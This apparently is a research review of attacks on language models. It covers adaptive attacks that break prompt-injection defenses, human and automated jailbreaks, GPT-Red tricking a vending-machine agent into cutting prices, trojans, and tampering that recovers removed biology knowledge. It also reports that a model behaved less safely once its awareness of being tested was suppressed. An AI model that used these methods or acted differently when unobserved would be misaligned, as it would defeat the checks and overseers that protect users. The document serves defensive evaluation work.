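| Defense | How it works | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from other text | Evolutionary | Over 95% success |
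| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Evolutionary | Over 95% success |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Gradient; reinforcement learning | 96%; 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the processing of harmful content | Reinforcement learning | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case tested |
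| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Evolutionary | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Evolutionary | Over 90% success, or about 90% for Model Armor |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Evolutionary | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
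| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Evolutionary | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the defense |

People also attacked the defenses in AgentDojo, and at least one participant succeeded in every challenge.

These results are strong evidence that the defenses were weak, but they don't show which attacks are better. The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense, used different benchmarks, and didn't try to equalize computation. They tried gradients on only one defense, RPO, where the gap of two percentage points is far too small to favor either method. Their judgment that gradient attacks are still unreliable comes from wider experience, and these experiments don't test it.

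Comparisons across papers give weak evidence in both directions. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers, while Geisler and colleagues' improved gradient search succeeded on at most half, but the two teams used different budgets and scoring methods. On Meta-SecAlign, the perfect score in *Claudini* is slightly higher than the score of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, but that search had the harder task of making an agent take a harmful action rather than just print one word.

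### Comparisons at equal cost

Attacks are harder to compare fairly on text than on images. Image researchers usually set the same limit on how much each attack can change the picture. *AdversariaLLM* explains that text has no natural equivalent, so papers often compare attacks that used different numbers of queries, hours or arithmetic operations.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after seeing each reply. On average, PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents to find a successful attack, while greedy coordinate gradient took 1.8 hours on a specialized processor. But PAIR sent its queries to models running on remote servers, so these times don't measure the total computation each method used.

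*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes counting every arithmetic operation instead, including those of the attacking model and the judge. A forward pass takes an estimated two operations per weight for each token. Suppose greedy coordinate gradient tests its usual 256,000 candidates at 100 tokens each, or 25.6 million tokens. A language-model attacker might use 40,000 tokens per attempt, in 20 rounds of 2,000. If the models are the same size, one gradient run uses as much computation as 640 attempts by the language model. Even if the attacking model is ten times as large and processes all the tokens, one gradient run still equals 64 attempts.

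Some attacks start from prompts that somebody else developed, and the same paper points out that this way of counting leaves out the effort that went into them. A language model trained on text about attacks has a similar head start.

Two comparisons from 2026 did account for the steps or compute an attack used, and neither found a consistent winner. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lowers an attack's score the more steps it takes. Greedy coordinate gradient did best against Vicuna, while PAP, which has a language model rewrite each request once to make it more persuasive, did better against another small model, Zephyr. In *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), attacks that only changed the prompt did slightly better at the smallest of three matched compute budgets, while the paper's own method, which alters activations, did better at the two larger ones.

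### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with their evolutionary search on the 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both had attempted. People as a group succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. But the group had a large advantage, because a scenario counted as a success for the group if any participant broke it, and the search ran only once on each.

Individual participants' results were closer to the search's. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably, since its results varied a lot between runs. They also note that participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

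The share of submissions that succeed differs greatly from the share of scenarios that somebody breaks. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MELON defense reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Despite this large reduction, an attacker who can keep trying could still break the scenario, because that takes only one success.

The earlier study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared people more directly with gradient methods. Experienced testers attacked four defenses on 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes per tester. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defenses, including greedy coordinate gradient and its predecessor AutoPrompt, and counted a request as broken if any of the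 six succeeded. People still had a higher success rate, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points.

That means that for at least 19.6% of the requests, people succeeded and all six automated attacks failed. A developer deciding whether to run gradient search as well would need to know the share of failures that only gradient search finds.

Much of the difference probably arose because the automated methods sent a single message, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. A person could begin with an innocent question and build on the answers, while greedy coordinate gradient optimized 20 tokens in one prompt. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison because the setups differed. But real users can hold long conversations, so an attack limited to one message misses many of the failures they could cause.

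Results from automated attacks also poorly predicted which defense would best resist people. The CYGNET defense had resisted those attacks better than the RR defense, but the human testers succeeded more often against CYGNET.

### Giving human testers a gradient

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much a partly gradient-based tool helped human testers. Their system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, continued short stories, and a classifier was supposed to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors looked for failures by rewriting passages describing injuries until the classifier accepted them.

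The tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's decision, which were those where its gradient was largest. When a contractor clicked a word, the tool offered replacements that were plausible according to a language model, sorted by how much they lowered the injury score. The contractor then decided whether the edited passage still described an injury, which no automatic check could do reliably.

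| Classifier | Average time per failure without the tool | Average time per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on earlier failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool reduced the time by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the stronger one. This is useful, but far smaller than the advantage gradients give on images. We also can't attribute all of the reduction to the gradient, because Ziegler and colleagues didn't test the highlighting separately from the suggested replacements. The suggestions alone might account for most of it.

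The task also suited gradients better than most chatbot tests do. A classifier gives one score for a fixed passage, so sampling doesn't interfere with the gradient. But a person still had to recognize the failure. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but they had no reliable automatic way to reward it and reported no strong results.

Their experiment does show why searching for failures is useful. On 100,033 ordinary passages, the original classifier and the most heavily trained one each missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Random testing showed no difference between them, but contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure in the heavily trained one. The contractors' examples were often borderline. Researchers using the same tool found more blatant failures, partly because they had different ideas about where to look.

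### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the clearest sign of how far language-model attackers have come since then. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, using about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In each exercise, GPT-Red can change one part of what a target model reads, such as a web page or an email. It tries drafts on the target, reads the responses and submits a final attack. Training rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, and rewards the target if it resists and finishes its original task. This method, in which both models improve together, is called self-play.

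Training uses gradients to adjust the weights of both models, but GPT-Red doesn't receive a gradient showing which words of its attack to change, even though OpenAI has its models' weights and could compute one. GPT-Red works from the target's responses, often together with their token probabilities. Wallace and colleagues say that optimization methods often need many queries and transfer poorly to new models or settings. They call these methods "distinct and complementary" to their own. Their main comparisons are with people and other language models, so GPT-Red's success doesn't show that a gradient search with the same resources would do worse.

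OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test of the system against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from an earlier public competition. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. The 13% figure for people measures something different from the 100% that Nasr and colleagues reported. Wallace and colleagues describe their figure as an average success rate, so many unsuccessful attempts can lower it even if some person succeeded in each scenario.

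GPT-Red could also test its drafts on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test drafts and considerably better when it could, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from access to the target. Wallace and colleagues say people may also find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers.

GPT-Red can attack systems whose gradients are very hard to compute. An AI agent in OpenAI's office ran a vending machine, talked to customers and set prices. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red only had to run the simulation, not compute its gradient.

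OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the most capable version of that model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override its instructions directly. GPT-5.6 failed more often when Wallace and colleagues tested it on difficult attacks and types of task that they had kept out of its training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each set, and 89% in the set where it did best.

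### Attackers that repeat themselves

A trained attacker can raise its success rate by repeatedly exploiting one weakness. In an earlier post on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), OpenAI observed that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Wallace and colleagues saw the same thing in early versions of GPT-Red, which often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single target. Training against many targets with different weaknesses rewarded more varied attacks.

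Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause. In each round of training, an attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviors and was rewarded only for success. Tava measured variety by converting attacks into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together and averaging the distances between attacks aimed at the same behavior. A value of 1 means as much variety as before training.

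After 12 rounds against a fixed target, the variety of attacks had fallen to 0.496. When the target also learned from the attacks, variety was still 0.891. Updating the target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than those that resembled earlier failures, so rewarding only success favored attacks similar to those that had already worked. Tava ran each condition only once, so the exact values are uncertain, and didn't test whether rewarding variety would prevent the narrowing.

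Narrowing matters because an attack success rate doesn't measure how many distinct failures an attacker finds. A developer may learn less from an attacker that succeeds 90% of the time with one trick than from one that succeeds 20% of the time in ten different ways. Standard greedy coordinate gradient starts each search from scratch, so earlier successes don't make it more likely to repeat the same attack. But searches that all use the same forced opening can miss the same failures.

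## Whether failures found inside the network can occur in use

A tester who has the model's weights can also search inside the network. One method looks for a prompt that activates a chosen feature, but that prompt may not make the model fail. Another looks for a change to the activations that does make the model fail, but there may be no prompt that could cause the same failure.

### Prompts that excite a chosen feature

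Vision researchers have long built maximally activating images. Text was harder, because nobody can change a token slightly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted greedy coordinate gradient to the task. (This is not the Thompson who evolved the tone discriminator.) Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, looks for prompts that excite the feature and still read something like ordinary text. It scores a prompt t of n tokens as

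L(t) = f(t) − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ

where f(t) is the feature's activation, Hᵢ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to token i after the tokens before it, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The average of the Hᵢ is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is higher for stranger text. Twelve-token snippets from the Pile, a large public collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat anything below 6 as within the ordinary range.

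The best λ varies from feature to feature, so the search keeps a population of eight prompts and uses eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. Two prompts found for the same neuron show why this helps. One ends in "so for example" and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The other is close to gibberish and has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. At λ = 0.1 the gibberish scores higher, by 9.34 to 6.99, and at λ = 1 the readable prompt scores higher, by 3.86 to 2.00. The search can keep both, and the tester can choose between them afterwards.

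The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. Shortlist 512 tokens for every position of each prompt, as greedy coordinate gradient does.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and replace one token in each copy with a token from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
4. Run the model on all the candidates, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Every 30 rounds, restart: pick a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best with it, and discard the others.
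6. Stop after 300 rounds.

The restarts help because the search often gets stuck at a prompt that no single swap can improve. Discarding most of the population makes the results worse at first, but within about ten rounds they are usually better than before at every level of fluency. A full run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

Thompson and colleagues examined one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, that responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found misspellings, such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", and combinations such as "ie example, if", which suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. A person reading the training data would be unlikely to find most of these. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search's prompts raised the activation 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples from 500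 million tokens of the Pile.

The results depended heavily on the random starting point. Over 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Activations above about 5 come mainly from example phrases, but many unrelated prompts can produce lower ones. A tester who ran the search once and reached 2.4 could have concluded that the neuron had nothing to do with examples. Another neuron, in an early layer, remained hard to interpret even at its highest activations, which came from words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending".

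In a broader test, the search had no advantage on readable text. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions (weighted combinations of activations) at each of seven layers and searched for prompts that moved the model's activations along them. With no limit on fluency, the search found prompts that moved activations further than the best examples from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When the search was limited to more fluent prompts (cross-entropy below 6), the Pile examples did slightly better.

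### What a strong response shows about behavior

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly excited part of an image network, then asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

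That experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ordering. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing new photographs that excited the feature very strongly or very weakly. Predicting a moderate response would presumably be harder.

Synthetic images can also mislead people about what a unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to an image network to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that appear during a search. Searching for the image that most activated a unit then produced a picture of a donut, although the unit responded to feathers in photographs. The same method scrambled the pictures for the network's entire last layer, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this method to hide something from an auditor.

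The problem also arises in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary network's activations for synthetic images of a class, such as cats, with its activations for real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to synthetic cats as to photographs of airplanes or flowers. Their similarity to synthetic cats rose only in the last third, so the synthetic images activated the "cat" output largely through different processing than the photographs did.

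Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, in general, knowing which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, isn't enough to reliably predict its response to any other input. Another unit could have the same two extremes and respond quite differently in between. The same reasoning applies to prompts. They recommend using maximally activating images to suggest explanations, not to confirm them.

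A prompt that strongly activates a feature may not cause a failure. Suppose researchers have labeled a feature "deception" because it is active during stories about lying. A prompt that doubles its activation might make the model lie, make it write about liars, or change nothing important. The tester has to run the prompt and read the answer to find out. To show that the feature caused the answer, the tester also has to suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes.

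A tester can avoid this gap by searching on an output instead. Thompson and colleagues, for example, searched for prompts that made "dog" Pythia's most likely next word, rejecting any that contained the word. One fairly readable result was about animals that can "quickly startle your". Their score measured the behavior itself, so they didn't have to link a feature to the output.

### Training against the worst change in activations

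Latent perturbations leave the prompt alone. Suppose f is the part of a network that turns an input x into activations at some layer, and g is the part that turns those activations into an output. Latent adversarial training looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where y is the desired output, L the loss, δ a change to the activations, ε the largest size allowed, and E the average over training examples. For each example, projected gradient descent looks for the δ that raises the loss most. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss in spite of that change. Ordinary adversarial training works the same way but adds the change to x.

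Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* why some failures may be easier to find by changing a network's internal activations than by changing its input. Networks gradually turn their inputs into more compressed and abstract representations. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives away discount codes whenever it mistakes a customer for an employee. Thousands of different conversations could cause this mistake, and a tester working in text has to find one of them. Inside the network, a single direction might represent "this person is an employee", so shifting the activations along it could reveal the failure.

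To test the idea, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each of several models. A trojan is a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on. They then trained the models on clean data, which contained no triggers, using latent perturbations, ordinary adversarial perturbations or random changes to the activations. For text, the ordinary perturbations changed the numbers that represent tokens, a method called embedding-space training.

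Latent training worked best on images. Casper and colleagues measured how much each method improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and resistance to attack. Against 18 kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training, latent training improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features of a photograph.

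The gains on text were small or inconsistent. With a classifier trained on Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, the advantage was 1.1% for human-written attacks and 1.0% for trojans. With Llama 2 7B, a small chatbot, latent training removed trojans better with one clean dataset, and ordinary adversarial training did better with another. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that gave good results, but a developer with fewer ways to check the results might choose a worse layer.

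Ordinary adversarial training often made the image network more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. On Llama 2, all three methods, including random changes, strengthened the trojans under some settings. A developer who doesn't know about a trojan could therefore strengthen it while trying to make the model safer.

### Aiming at a chosen failure

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for a change to the activations that made a particular bad answer likely, then trained the model to give a good answer despite the change. They usually perturbed four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

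They first used the method to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples, with greedy coordinate gradient | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

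The last column combines latent perturbations with embedding-space training, so the improvement may not all come from the latent perturbations. Refusal training alone seems to have made PAIR more successful. The added robustness came with a small drop in the score on a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The method also needed relatively little computation, so the search over activations could be repeated throughout training. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with R2D2, which trains a model on suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient. Their method did at least as well on all but one measure and used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes.

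They also tested five models in which a trojan keyword switched on harmful answers. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, without using the keyword in training, and a separate model scored the answers for safety. With the keyword present, one model scored −12.9 before this training and −8.7 after it. Adding latent perturbations to the training raised that score to 2.7, not far below the 4.3 the model scored without the keyword. The perturbations helped with all five models, while ordinary preference training strengthened one of the trojans.

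Sheshadri and colleagues had less success at making models forget dangerous knowledge. An attacker who retrained the model up to 20 times on the same two examples recovered 75% of the lost performance on average. Latent perturbations reduced this to 60%. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and the results depended on the layer, data and perturbation size.

Latent training may also introduce a weakness. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. In each, they found the direction that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones and removed it from the activations. The version with latent training then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4%, and the version with embedding-space training 38.1%.

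With 520 requests, the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance, but the gap to 38.1% is too large. Abbas and colleagues found that latent training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54% in the original model. An attacker who can compute those directions may therefore find refusal easier to remove. The version with latent training was better at resisting directions taken from the other models, though.

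### Activations that no prompt produces

A perturbation can produce activations that never occur in use. Suppose a network takes one real number x, computes two activations, x and x², and fails whenever the second is negative. At x = 0.1 the activations are 0.1 and 0.01, and lowering the second by 0.02 makes the network fail. But the square of a real number is never negative, so no input can cause this failure.

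Now suppose the network fails whenever the second activation is above 0.04. Raising that activation by slightly more than 0.03 would reveal the failure, and an input of 0.21 would cause it. A tester who saw only the perturbations couldn't tell which of the two failures could occur in use.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every pattern of activations. They regard training on the others as an advantage, because it may cover failures that developers don't foresee. They also keep every activation within the range it took on the current batch of examples. In the toy network, this rule would exclude a negative square. It would still allow a first activation of 0.1 with a second of 0.5 if each value had occurred separately, although no input produces both.

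Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. They proved that, under their assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. A model can read only a limited number of different prompts, so the activations those prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A point shifted by a steering vector has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another.

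However, an exact match is too strict a standard for safety, because even a shift too small to affect the output would almost surely produce activations that no prompt matches exactly. It matters more whether some prompt comes close enough to cause the same failure, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

Researchers looked for prompts that would produce steered activations in three small models. A method that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally.

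They also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones. A prompt may therefore cause the same kind of failure as steering, even if no prompt can produce the steered activations.

Mishra and colleagues then compared steering with an attack that forces the model to begin its answer with a particular word. On six ordinary chatbots, forcing the first word succeeded on 77% to almost 100% of harmful requests, and steering succeeded on at least 98%. On a Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, forcing the first word never succeeded, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests.

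That 91% looks like a false alarm, but one failed attack doesn't show that text can't break the model. Sheshadri and colleagues broke their own latent-trained Llama 3 8B with a prompt they wrote by hand, which presented the question as part of a history course.

The size of a perturbation also helps indicate whether a failure could occur in use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and versions with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Steering restored much of the correct behavior on the shuffled prompts, but the vectors that did so were 77 times the size of the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in one model, and 26 times in the other. Steering with vectors the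 size of that natural difference had almost no effect.

The steered models were therefore giving the right answers without being in the state that normally produces them. Shih and colleagues had picked settings in which steering worked well, so they can't say how common this is. They also built a case in which an edit did change a state the model uses, by training a model to track a hidden value through a series of moves and then editing the activations that stored the value. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

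Testers can check whether their perturbations look natural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its changes to Gemma 3's activations stayed within the variation seen across 3,000 ordinary trials. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a more general sign that activations are natural, which is that their overall size usually grows moderately as they pass through a model's layers. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations often shrink. At the layer where it worked best in each of three models, this measure distinguished the two kinds with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

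A tester could discard perturbations that fail such a check. But Finlayson and colleagues used random artificial activations, and an optimizer might find harmful ones that pass. They also found that later layers gradually make artificial activations look more natural, so a perturbation that looks unnatural where the tester applies it may lead to a state that a prompt could also produce.

The search could also stay closer to natural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that these activations can lie along a curve, and that moving them along it gave outputs closer to the intended ones than moving them in a straight line.

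### Whether the tests err on the safe side

Some researchers accept false alarms as the price of caution, much as engineers design buildings to bear heavier loads than they expect. Let R be the set of activations that relevant inputs can produce, and B the set that the tester searches. If B contains all of R, then

max over R of the loss ≤ max over B of the loss.

If the searched region B contains R, the set of activations that real inputs produce, then a model that is safe everywhere in B is safe on all those inputs. In practice, B is usually a small region around the activations from a limited set of prompts, so it may leave out some of R. The search may also miss the worst point in B, and then the highest loss it finds could be lower than the loss on some real input. Only experiments can show how conservative such a test is.

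Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the largest such experiment among these studies. They used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved versions at several stages, which gave 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter a model's activations or weights. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for four of the methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

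| Removal method | Before attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The evidence for a cautious estimate comes mainly from fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack. On 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. For latent perturbations, Che and colleagues report a weaker result, that models more vulnerable to them also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks.

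One training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model facts it had lost, but this was far too little training to teach the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

Tampering with the network gives a cautious but very loose estimate of what text attacks can do. For representation rerouting, text attacks raised the score by 2 points and tampering by 40. None of the methods resisted every attack, and the one that best resisted fine-tuning left the model unable to write fluently without difficulty. Tampering can show that dangerous knowledge remains, but it gives little indication of how easily someone could extract it using only text.

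Tampering results improved predictions of how well the most successful text attack would do. When four attack results were used as predictors, allowing some to come from tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results didn't consistently help predict the average success of text attacks. Nearly all of the 65 models are also successive versions from eight training runs on one base model, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be. When Che and colleagues switched to a different biology test, the tampering results predicted performance on it poorly.

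They repeated the experiment with nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again beat the five text attacks on eight of the nine, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and text attacks. They also tried Cascade, a private attack that works over several turns of conversation. Its success correlated with that of the tampering attacks, but the tampering attacks generally didn't exceed it. The estimate was meant to be cautious, but it was generally too low for an attack that, like Li and colleagues' human testers, could use more than one message.

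*TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many tampering attacks in one toolkit. It also measures how useful a model remains after tampering, which matters because a model that agrees to a harmful request but can no longer answer it well is less dangerous.

If a model's weights are public, failures that appear under tampering can happen in use, because an attacker can alter the activations or retrain the model. The dispute is mainly about closed models, whose users can usually send only text.

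### Steering in pre-release audits

Developers can also use steering to address a problem with their own tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the developer tries to suppress that recognition. The usual recipe for a steering vector is

v = (average activations on one set of prompts) − (average activations on a contrasting set).

One set might contain obvious tests and the other ordinary requests. The developer then subtracts a multiple of v from the model's activations while the model answers. This requires access to the activations but no gradient. Because the developer gets v by contrasting the two sets, not by searching for the most harmful vector, the result doesn't estimate the worst case.

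Anthropic used steering in this way on Claude 4.5, released in 2025. According to Mishra and colleagues, the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but suppressing its awareness of being tested increased unsafe behavior, to 8% in one trial. This account is second-hand, and they cite the report on the earlier Claude 4 models for it.

A model in use certainly reaches the state the developer wants to create, in which it doesn't suspect a test, because many of its conversations don't look like tests. But steering may disrupt the model in some other way instead of recreating that state. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task, but Qwen also responded to several other vectors of the same size. An auditor can therefore try unrelated vectors of equal size, and can scale the intended vector down to the natural difference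 between the two sets of prompts. If the unsafe behavior appears only with the intended vector and persists at its natural size, the model probably behaves that way when it doesn't suspect a test. If the behavior appears only when the vector is dozens of times larger, the auditor would learn more from a test realistic enough that the model doesn't recognize it.

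## Whether search can find rare or hidden triggers

Testing misses some failure inputs because they are rare, and others because they contain a trigger that somebody planted and kept secret. Gradients can help find rare accidental failures and estimate how often they will happen. A well-made secret trigger can leave a search with no useful gradient to follow, although many of the triggers that researchers have planted left traces that testers could use.

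### Estimating a failure too rare to sample

If a model gives a forbidden output on one input in 100 million, a probability of 10⁻⁸, a tester who runs 65,536 random inputs should expect about 0.0007 failures. The test will almost certainly find none, just as it would if the true probability were 10⁻²⁰.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the tester's distribution. Then

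P(failure) = the average of F(x) · p(x)/q(x) over inputs drawn from q,

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the input's weight. If ordinary use produces an input with probability 10⁻¹⁵ and the tester's distribution produces it with probability 10⁻⁸, its weight is 10⁻⁷, because the tester sees it ten million times too often. Now suppose the model fails on 10% of the tester's inputs and those failures have an average weight of 10⁻⁷. The estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸, which is correct, and it rests on about 6,550 failures instead of none.

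The formula is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failing input. But if q very rarely produces some important kind of failure, a sample of ordinary size will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used gradients to build such distributions. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and jumbled English or Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 2³² inputs of each kind (about 4.3 billion) to learn the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then make about 2¹⁶ model calls (65,536,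 as in the example above).

One of their two gradient methods treats each position in the input separately. It draws token v at position i with a probability proportional to

pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where pᵢ(v) is the token's ordinary probability, sᵢ(v) is the average slope of the target's score with respect to that token, and T sets how strongly the slopes count. With T = 1, a token whose slope is 3 units higher than another's becomes about 20 times as likely relative to it. The slopes depend on which inputs the method samples, and the sampling depends on the slopes, so the method starts from ordinary inputs and updates both over 256 batches.

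This works badly when tokens matter in combination. If the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens are identical, no change to either position alone will capture that. The other gradient method therefore assigns each whole input a probability q(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the model's score for the target. There are too many inputs to compute these probabilities directly, so the method samples inputs with a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, much as greedy coordinate gradient does, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x).

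Wu and Hilton's activation-based estimator runs the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching for failing ones, and records the activations just before the output. It splits each activation into a component along one direction, chosen for its effect on the target token, and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, each unusual value turns up about 6.5 times, but the two probably never occur together. Recombining gives 65,536² (about 4.3 billion) artificial activations, of which about 43 have both unusual values, so the estimated probability of the target is about 10⁻⁸.

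That calculation is valid only if the two parts vary independently, and they often don't in real activations. Wu and Hilton found that the estimator was still less accurate than the gradient methods even with many more samples.

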